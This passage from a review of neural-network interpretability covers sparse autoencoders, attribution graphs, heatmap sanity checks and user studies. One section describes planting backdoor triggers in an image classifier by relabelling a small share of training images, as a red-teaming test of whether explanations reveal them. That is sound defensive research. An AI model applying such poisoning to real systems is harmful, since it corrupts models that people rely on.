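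Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Random orderings would produce this pattern for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost none in all four, so even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce.

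The study is weaker evidence against text features in general. BERT's 768 numbers are entries in a vector that one layer passes to the next. Unlike the units of most image classifiers, they do not form a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that promote one particular next word may not produce the illusion, because their behaviour should be more consistent across contexts.

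People can also mislabel image latents, for example by labeling a latent that responds to branches as "bird". But the branches are visible in the photographs, so a viewer who suspects the mistake can check quickly.

### The right moment but the wrong measurement

Many kinds of data have a layout but no natural picture. A hospital monitor, for example, might record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen every minute. A good explanation of an alarm would identify both the measurement and the time.

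Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on artificial data. Each example was a grid of 50 measurements at 50 time steps, filled with random values. They added a constant to certain cells for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew which cells were informative. They made 70 datasets this way, trained several types of sequence network, and applied ten methods that score how much each cell contributed to the output. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

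The methods often found the right time steps but marked almost every measurement at those steps as important, whether or not it was informative. In the hospital example, this would attribute the alarm to everything recorded at 3:10.

Ismail and colleagues then treated the same grids as images and trained an ordinary convolutional network on them. This time the heatmaps highlighted the informative cells. When they instead fed handwritten digits to the sequence networks, treating one axis of the image as time, the heatmaps were poor. The ability to locate a feature therefore seems to depend on the network's design, not on whether the data is a picture. A convolutional image network handles both axes of the grid in the same way, while a sequence network usually mixes all the measurements at a time step in its first layer.

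Turning every time series into an image often makes the network less accurate. Ismail and colleagues instead propose a two-step calculation. It first masks each time step and records how much the heatmap changes, then does the same for each measurement within the important time steps, and multiplies the two scores. Suppose masking the 3:10 time step changes the heatmap by 6, masking blood pressure changes it by 5, and masking oxygen by 0.5. Blood pressure at 3:10 then scores 30 and oxygen scores 3. The method improved the heatmaps substantially.

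The study tested methods that attribute a network's output to its inputs, so it does not show whether features inside a sequence network are equally hard to locate. Even for images, the advantage is smaller in vision transformers, because attention moves information between patches.

### Words change in jumps

Gradient ascent can raise a pixel's brightness from 0.40 to 0.41 and still produce a valid pixel. It can also adjust the vector for a word such as "cat" gradually, but the new vector will usually not match any word. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes an earlier workaround: running many short artificial phrases through a model and looking for a common theme among those that most activate a neuron.

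People predicted a unit's activations better from photographs than from synthesized pictures, so synthesis matters less than one might expect. Searching a dataset for examples that activate a unit also works for text, although results from BERT show that one dataset is not enough.

Text also has the advantage that its parts are easier to remove. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* that a program can delete a word and still have a text that the model accepts. An image classifier cannot accept a picture with a hole in it, so the program has to fill the hole. LIME, a popular method that removes parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, fills each region with its average colour. The average colour of a patch of clear blue sky is almost the same blue, so the output would hardly change. The sky would then seem unimportant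 even if the network relied on it.

Labels also give images less of an advantage than they used to. Network Dissection depended on them, but language models can now describe text features without any. Text is already divided into words, while Chiaburu and colleagues had to caption their images piece by piece before a language model could name the features.

### Income, age and postcode

Tables of numbers are the hardest case for showing a feature. Suppose a bank's network has a hidden neuron with the activation

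ReLU(0.8 × income − 0.5 × age + 0.6 × postcode score)

Income and age are in standard deviations above or below the average, and the postcode score is a number that the network has learned for each postcode. These three applicants have the same activation:

| Applicant | Income | Age | Postcode score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | 0.8 |

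Applicant A is a high earner of average age, applicant B is a younger person with an average income, and applicant C is a young person with a low income and a favourable postcode. No ordinary word describes what they share. The top-activating rows would show rich young people in favourable postcodes, and no one like applicant C. Gradient ascent would raise income, lower age and raise the postcode score until each reached its limit, which reveals only the signs of the weights.

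Sokol and Flach observe that images and text stay readable however many numbers represent them, while people can visualize tabular data in at most about three dimensions. To explain a prediction from a table in terms people can follow, a method usually has to divide columns into ranges, such as ages 30 to 45, and the explanation then depends on where the ranges begin and end.

In one respect, the bank's neuron is easier to explain than a stripe detector, because its formula is short, exact and made of named columns. That stops being true when the network has 40 columns and several layers, but many tables do not need such a network. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) leaves tables out of its comparison of explanation methods because people typically analyze them with linear models or decision trees, which are already readable.

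### Tracing a diagnosis through a language model

The strongest objection to the claim that these explanations work best for images is that people can read text too, and much recent work on intermediate features concerns language models. Some of this work explains more than image studies usually do, because it connects features into a sequence of steps. An attribution graph diagrams such a sequence for one output. Each node is a feature, an input token or a possible next token, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another.

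Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts the output of the small network that a transformer applies at each position. If *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the model's running vector at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted output are

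*a*<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>*x*<sup>ℓ</sup>)

*ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>ℓ′≤ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>ℓ′→ℓ</sup>*a*<sup>ℓ′</sup>

A feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and every later one, so the graph doesn't need a separate copy of the feature for each layer.

Replacing the small networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

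To explain one particular output, they correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, although it may still reach it in a different way. Because attention no longer changes, the effect of one feature on another is linear, and the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

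*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a<sub>s</sub>w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s* and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the total weight of all the direct paths from *s* to *t*. Suppose a feature for a disease receives input from features for pregnancy (activation 3, weight 0.5), high blood pressure (activation 2, weight 0.4) and headache (activation 1, weight 0.2). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives arrows of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2. These add up to 2.5, so pregnancy supplies 60% of the total.

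Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential nodes. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and still explain about 80% of the behaviour. A person then reads example texts for the remaining features, labels them and groups similar ones. Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model, for example by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation.

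Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model had to name one other symptom to ask about for a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

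The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active. In the graph, they received input from the features for the patient's condition, most strongly pregnancy, then blood pressure. They activated features for other signs of preeclampsia, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

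This is better evidence than a set of readable features, because the graph predicted that the answer depended on preeclampsia and the intervention confirmed it. But this was a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis. In another case, where the model suggested asking about chest pain, the graph did not show whether the model was comparing the two likely diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

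*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that the preeclampsia graph can justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. It also suggests that superficial reasoning could show up in a graph as arrows running straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", without passing through a diagnosis.

### What 2026 added

Later work casts doubt on that test. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment on a tiny hand-built network whose workings were known. The network had four yes-or-no inputs. Its first layer checked whether exactly one of the first two was true and whether exactly one of the last two was true, and its second layer checked whether both conditions held. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned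 a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the answer.

The training objective causes this because it penalises active features but adds little penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers found that nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while transcoders trained for single layers spread them fairly evenly. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the model's true steps. But if the bias is common, a direct arrow from symptom to answer would not prove that the model skipped the diagnosis. The preeclampsia result is more reliable because the graph contained the middle step and the intervention supported it.

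Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully labelling a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. They had a language model describe and group the features instead, for 3 to 61 cents per graph. They tested this on 100 questions with a known middle step. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer Austin. The groups included the middle step in 97 cases. Suppressing that step made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely.

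The labels were too coarse for arithmetic, however. Patel and colleagues also searched 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, used a language model to choose ten to examine closely, and found two interesting. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process using plain neurons instead of a transcoder. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and they could change the answer by adjusting them.

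Graphs can be useful even if nobody examines the features. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that look up documents before answering. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers the researchers classed as unfaithful. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to distinguish the two using the graph's structure.

The original graphs show what information attention moved between words but not why. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, now offers graphs that include attention features for one small model, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

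Researchers have also brought the method back to images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to vision transformers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that take both images and text, with human experts working out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 small networks in an image generator with transcoders, and the generator still produces qualitatively the same images.

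Feature-based explanation also works for text, which now has the best examples of how one feature leads to another. The advantage of images is that a person can often guess within seconds what a visual feature responds to, while the preeclampsia graph required reading many passages about pregnancy, blood pressure and liver disease.

### Images that most people cannot read

Even with images, how useful these explanations are depends on the viewer. If the nine chest X-rays that most activate a feature all have a faint white haze at the base of one lung, a radiologist might recognise fluid. Most people would see nine similar grey pictures, and even if they noticed the haze, they could not tell whether it came from an illness or from the way the X-ray was taken.

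Tissue slides are also hard for lay viewers to interpret. Laboratories stain tissue to make its parts visible, and a common stain turns cell nuclei purple. A pathologist looks at the size, shape and arrangement of the nuclei, which a lay viewer sees as purple dots. The shade of purple also varies between laboratories, so a feature could respond to which laboratory stained the slide instead of to the disease. Only someone familiar with staining would be likely to suspect this.

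Satellite images often include bands of infrared light, which people can't see. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light, so a network that maps crops may well learn a feature that compares the two. To display this feature, software has to assign a visible colour to the infrared band, and the picture depends on that choice. A feature that combines ten bands is harder to interpret by eye, more like a mixture of income, age and postcode than like stripes.

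Viewers can also overlook cues in ordinary photographs, such as the watermarks that Achtibat and colleagues found a network using. A faint texture covering the whole image would be even harder to notice, and people would tend to name a feature that detects it after the objects in the images that activate the feature most strongly.

In these cases the picture still has the same or nearly the same form as the network's input, but the viewer doesn't know the concept or doesn't think to apply it. An expert can often supply the concept, which a lay viewer usually won't get from seeing more pictures.

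### Easier to read is not more accurate

A feature can be easy to recognise but have little to do with the output, as Sharma's aircraft latents showed. Conversely, the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement accurately explained the output, though many of them may have had no clear meaning.

People's preferences do not establish which explanation is accurate either. Jeyakumar and colleagues asked 455 crowd workers to choose between pairs of explanations for the same prediction, and collected 4,970 valid answers. The networks classified small photographs, the sentiment of tweets, spoken words and heartbeats recorded by an electrocardiogram (ECG). The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two options, so 50% means no preference.

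| Method | What it shows | Images | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Training examples with similar activations | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Heatmap from feature maps | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency map | Heatmap from input gradients | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| LIME | Influence of each word or region | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | Estimated contribution of each part | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
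| Anchor | Words or regions that form a rule for the answer | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

For images, audio and heartbeats, participants preferred a method that compares activations in the last convolutional layer and shows the training examples that match the input most closely. This method uses intermediate features without labelling them. For text, the closest examples often seemed unrelated to the input tweet, and participants preferred to see which words had influenced the answer.

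The ECG result should make us cautious about what these preferences mean. The researchers did not expect participants to be able to classify heartbeats, so they supplied the right answer in the attention-check questions. Participants still strongly preferred the similar examples. They could see that two traces looked alike, but most presumably could not judge whether the likeness was medically relevant.

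Jeyakumar and colleagues also describe how a heatmap for a photograph of an airplane might highlight the sky, when people expect it to highlight the airplane. If the network did rely on the sky, participants who rejected the heatmap would be rejecting the more accurate explanation. The similar examples would probably show other airplanes against the sky, which looks reasonable whether the network relied on the airplane or the sky.

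## Whether an explanation matches what the network computed

People who reject a heatmap because it marks the sky behind an airplane are judging its plausibility, or how reasonable it looks, rather than its faithfulness to what the network computed. A third property, completeness, is how much of that computation the explanation accounts for. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) sets a demanding standard for completeness, requiring enough detail about the variables the network used for someone to understand what the network is doing. A simpler check is whether the contributions in an explanation add up to the output.

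An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. In the zebra example, stripes added 2.4 to the zebra logit, the horse-shaped body 1.2 and grass 0.6, for a total of 4.2. Consider three explanations of that total:

| Explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grass added 0.6." | Yes | No | No |
| "The upright mane added 2.0." | No | Yes | No |
| "Grass added 3.0, the body 1.0 and stripes 0.2." | No | No | Yes |

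This network has no feature for upright manes, although zebras have them. The last explanation accounts for all 4.2 points but divides them incorrectly.

An incomplete explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. Afroogh and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's example of a method that produced almost the same heatmap to explain why a photograph of a dog might be a "husky" and why it might be a "flute". Even if the network used the highlighted region for both answers, the heatmaps don't show what distinguished the two answers.

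### Heatmaps from a scrambled network

Someone looking at a heatmap can compare it with the photograph and with their own idea of what matters, but not with the network's computation. If the heatmap outlines a bird, perhaps the network relied on the bird, or perhaps the method outlines anything with clear edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the second possibility is real. Some popular methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network at all. (Synthesized pictures of features are no safer to judge by eye, since researchers have altered networks to make those pictures show something unrelated.)

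Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real task.

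| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel on the logit | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or an average of several gradients, multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |

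For the methods with mixed results, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers were randomized. But once the top layers were random, the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Only the size of the scores still matched the image, because these methods multiply by the pixel values. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is zero in any network, and the heatmap for a white digit on a black background keeps the digit's shape whatever the weights are.

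Later researchers disputed which methods should have failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients and several similar methods do respond to random weights without the multiplication by the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the tasks used in the tests. When a photograph contains a single object, almost any heatmap will mark it, whether or not training had any effect. The researchers made images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its heatmaps differed from those of a random network, so both it and the plain gradient passed. The researchers still agree that a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network is useless for debugging it.

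The result also depends on how one measures similarity. By one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. The test is also weak, because a program that printed new random noise for every network would pass it.

### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

A more practical test is whether explanations expose a network that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They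 ran the same tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They confirmed that a network relied on the cue by adding it to images the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps marked it. For the hand X-rays, they scored each heatmap on its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the X-rays and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the dog photographs. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network had used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur,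 even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where a heatmap can't mark it. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of normal and tag-reliant networks did differ on such images, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays. But an ordinary user has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause. TCAV detected the tag if someone tested a concept for tags, but its scores for the ordinary clinical concepts gave no significant sign of a problem.

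*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But a measurable trace of a shortcut is useful only if somebody notices it, so evidence from people is more relevant. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

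| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but the median rating fell below the midpoint only among those who saw TCAV scores and had been warned. Participants who saw influential training images also rated the normal classifier 3, so their doubts had little to do with the shortcut.

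### Twelve planted faults

Heatmaps need an input that contains the cue, but feature synthesis can in principle produce the cue from the network alone. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured how well this works by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. For each fault they changed the label of a small share of the training images, about one in 3,000 or one in 1,500, so that the network learned to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger was present. There were three types:

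| Trigger | Example | How often the fault worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | The look of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues then used nine synthesis methods, two of them new, to make pictures of the trigger behind each wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures per fault and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people averaged less than 50% correct, and no method worked for the styles. People did best when shown pictures from all nine methods together, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

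Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer to find the ten that most raised the wrong answer's logit, then synthesized pictures for those ten. These pictures helped people less than pictures synthesized for the logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of single neurons add irrelevant features that distract people. They did not test SAE latents, which might do better.

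They also tested 16 heatmap methods on the easier task of marking the pasted picture in a photograph that contained it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector.

The eight options also made people's task easier than a real inspection, where nobody supplies a list that includes the fault. Someone who can pick "fork" from eight options might not think of forks when shown the same pictures without the list.

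### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Explanations based on SAEs have a gap of their own. An SAE splits a layer's activations *x* into a reconstruction *x̂*, which is a sum of latents, and an error *e*:

*x* = *x̂* + *e*

The network computes its output from the activation *x*, but the explanation covers only *x̂*, the reconstruction of *x* from the latents. If the next step is linear with weights *w*, the logit is *w*·*x̂* + *w*·*e*, where *e* = *x* − *x̂*, and no latent describes *w*·*e*.

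Even a small SAE reconstruction error can leave out features that strongly affect the output. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions, one for fur texture with a variance of 99 and one for watermarks with a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the texture explains 99% of the layer's variance. But if the logit gives texture a weight of 0.1 and watermarks a weight of 3, texture contributes 0.1² × 99 = 0.99 to the logit's variance and watermarks contribute 3² × 1 = 9. An explanation based on the SAE's latents would describe the animal's fur and omit the watermark, which accounts for about 90% of the variation in the logit.

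Real SAEs often leave out more than 1%, and those that Korznikov and colleagues fully trained on Gemma 2 2B left out 15%. Researchers can test how this gap affects outputs by running the network on the reconstruction and checking whether the answer changes. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model, built from cross-layer transcoders, matched the original model's next token on only half of a set of fairly hard prompts. Errors accumulate over the replacement model's 18 layers, so a single SAE should change the output less. The CFM image classifier lost little accuracy by working from SAE latents, but its final layer had been trained to use them.

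The error nodes in an attribution graph show how much of the influence on the answer passed through the part of the activations that the features failed to reconstruct. They don't show what that part contained, so a graph that sends much of its influence through error nodes accounts for the full answer only numerically, as the third zebra explanation does, and leaves much of it unexplained.

### Four explanations of a cancer diagnosis

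If methods give different explanations of the same output, those explanations can't all be complete and faithful. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, its successor Grad-CAM++, SHAP, and two versions of LIME for three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The study gives a milder picture of the disagreement than the health news site Yesil Science did when it reported on the study in August 2026. The site's article, *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs*, said that the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most".

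Da Silva measured agreement with experts as the overlap (IoU) between the area each heatmap highlighted and the area pathologists had marked as cancer, on up to 2,847 patches. He measured faithfulness with an erasure test, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour, step by step, and records the average drop in the predicted probability of cancer. The overlap scores are for the most accurate network, and the erasure scores are averages over all three networks.

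| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Drop after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists best and SHAP did best on erasure, but each scored close to the other on both tests, so choosing between them involves little trade-off between matching expert judgment and matching what the network computed. The methods also agreed fairly well with each other. If two methods had highlighted areas of equal size, the overlap would typically have been about 71% of each area for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME, 68% for Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, and 52% for the pair that agreed least.

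It is unclear whether SHAP really matched the pathologists less well than Grad-CAM++. Da Silva reports no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.12), but also gives 95% confidence intervals for the two averages that are far apart. These results are hard to reconcile, because with so many patches a gap of 0.06 should be many standard errors wide.

Da Silva treats agreement between methods as a sign that the highlighted regions drove the diagnosis. It is some evidence, but methods can share a bias, such as a preference for high-contrast regions like dark cell nuclei. He also argues that the networks probably learned real signs of disease, because the more accurate ones produced heatmaps closer to the pathologists' markings. The correlation between accuracy and this closeness is 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network, but these include only three networks, and so only three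 levels of accuracy. The overlap scores also leave out every patch that the network misclassified, where a pathologist would most need a correct explanation.

Erasure tests share a weakness with ablation, because the network never saw tissue with patches of average colour in training. They can also conflict with expert judgment in ways that are hard to interpret. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in which BERT chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology patients. Removing the words that a heatmap ranked highest made the model much less accurate, so the heatmap passed the test. But experts found that the heatmap often missed clinically decisive words and favoured generic ones. The experts could judge only which words should have mattered, so the model may have relied on the wrong words and the heatmap correctly showed this, or the heatmap may have been unfaithful and the erasure test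 too weak to detect it.

### The case for known answers

In the tests with planted cues, researchers knew what a correct explanation would contain because they had put the cue there. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that all explanation methods should be tested this way. They argue that researchers should first define the question a method is meant to answer, then check the method by theory and on data for which they know the correct answer. If nobody specifies which features LIME should highlight, whatever it highlights counts as important, and there is no way to show that its explanation is wrong.

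Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the thing predicted. Suppose that a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at every age, while normal blood pressure is 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70. A network could compute

score = measured pressure − normal pressure for the patient's age

A reading of 135 gives a score of 20 for a 30-year-old, who probably has the disease, and 0 for a 70-year-old, who probably doesn't. The network needs the patient's age as an input, although age alone doesn't indicate who is ill. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to such variables, called suppressors, including gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They also list the erasure test, so a method that correctly gave age no importance as a sign of disease could be rated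 less faithful. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes simulations in which various methods failed to identify suppressors as unimportant, and recommends routine simulations with realistic data for each field of use.

But crediting age is a mistake only if the explanation is meant to show which features are responsible for the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) calls this the truth about the data, and distinguishes it from the truth about the model, meaning which features influenced its prediction. Age did influence the prediction, since changing the 30-year-old's recorded age to 70 would lower the score from 20 to 0. The framework judges explanations by the truth about the model, and uses artificial data in which researchers can change a feature without creating an unnatural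 input.

Haufe and colleagues answer that people usually want explanations for tasks that require the first kind of truth, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or choosing a treatment. A doctor who sees that age counted against the diagnosis can't tell whether the network treats old age as protective or corrects blood pressure for age. The weights could be identical in both cases, and the doctor could distinguish them only by knowing how age and blood pressure are related in the data. A faithful explanation can therefore lead a careful reader to a false conclusion about the disease.

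Afroogh and colleagues, who include Haufe, draw a more radical conclusion. They recommend that experts verify a model's outputs, and that developers of opaque models stop offering users post-hoc explanations as grounds for trust. Part of their argument is a dilemma. If a second model explained an opaque one faithfully and completely, the first would no longer be opaque and the explanation would be superfluous. If it explained only part, a third model would be needed to explain how the two were related, then a fourth, and so on. The second half is unconvincing, because researchers can sometimes test a partial explanation directly. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features and the language model's answer changed, they needed no third model to interpret the result. Afroogh and colleagues do accept this kind of analysis as a tool for developers.

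Tests with known answers are also limited, because planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so a planted fault may be much easier to find than a real one. Success on their test is therefore weak evidence that a method would work in practice. Failure should be stronger evidence that it wouldn't, since a method that misses a cue controlling over 90% of answers seems unlikely to find a subtle one. But Casper and colleagues are cautious even about this, because they used only 12 faults and multiple-choice questions. Natural shortcuts may also consist of many weak cues, such as the contrast, cropping and noise typical of one hospital's scanner, and a method that finds a planted smiley face could miss all of them.

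## Whether explanations help people judge outputs

A doctor can read an accurate account of what a network computed and still be no better at using its answer. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will answer for a new input, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or make better decisions with the network's help.

An explanation can help people predict a network's answers, make more accurate decisions, or spot the network's mistakes, and each benefit can occur without the others. Someone who learns that a network classifies any leaf with a toothed edge as birch can predict its answers without knowing whether they are right. If a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly and a network 80%, an explanation that persuades her to copy the network every time raises her accuracy to 80%, although she can't spot any of its mistakes. A doctor who does notice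 a mistake may still not know the right diagnosis. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust or understand the network, but someone could give a high rating whether they get all three benefits or none.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

In the experiments with synthesized pictures, people predicted the activation of a single unit. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict the answers of a whole classifier. Each of the 1,150 crowd workers completed three rounds of studying five images with the classifier's answers, then predicting its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

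One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier, to account for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups, where guessing would score 50%.

| Heatmap while studying | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
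|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Heatmaps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. The classifier had misclassified half of the animals in this task, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help, but a heatmap that marked the snow showed what the classifier was relying on. On the leaves, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap, but Grad-CAM was not. No method helped with the foxes.

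Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where the classifier looked but not what it found there. As support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions marked for the two classes looked more alike. The evidence is limited to three pairs of classes, but the age-estimation heatmaps that all marked the eyes had the same problem. Methods that name or show features might do better, but this experiment did not include any.

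The researchers also scored each heatmap method with an erasure test of faithfulness. The scores did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the least useful methods had the highest scores.

### Picking the right answer out of four

People can predict a network's output without knowing when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell when a network was wrong, using 950 crowd workers and four kinds of explanation. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores. The other two came from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

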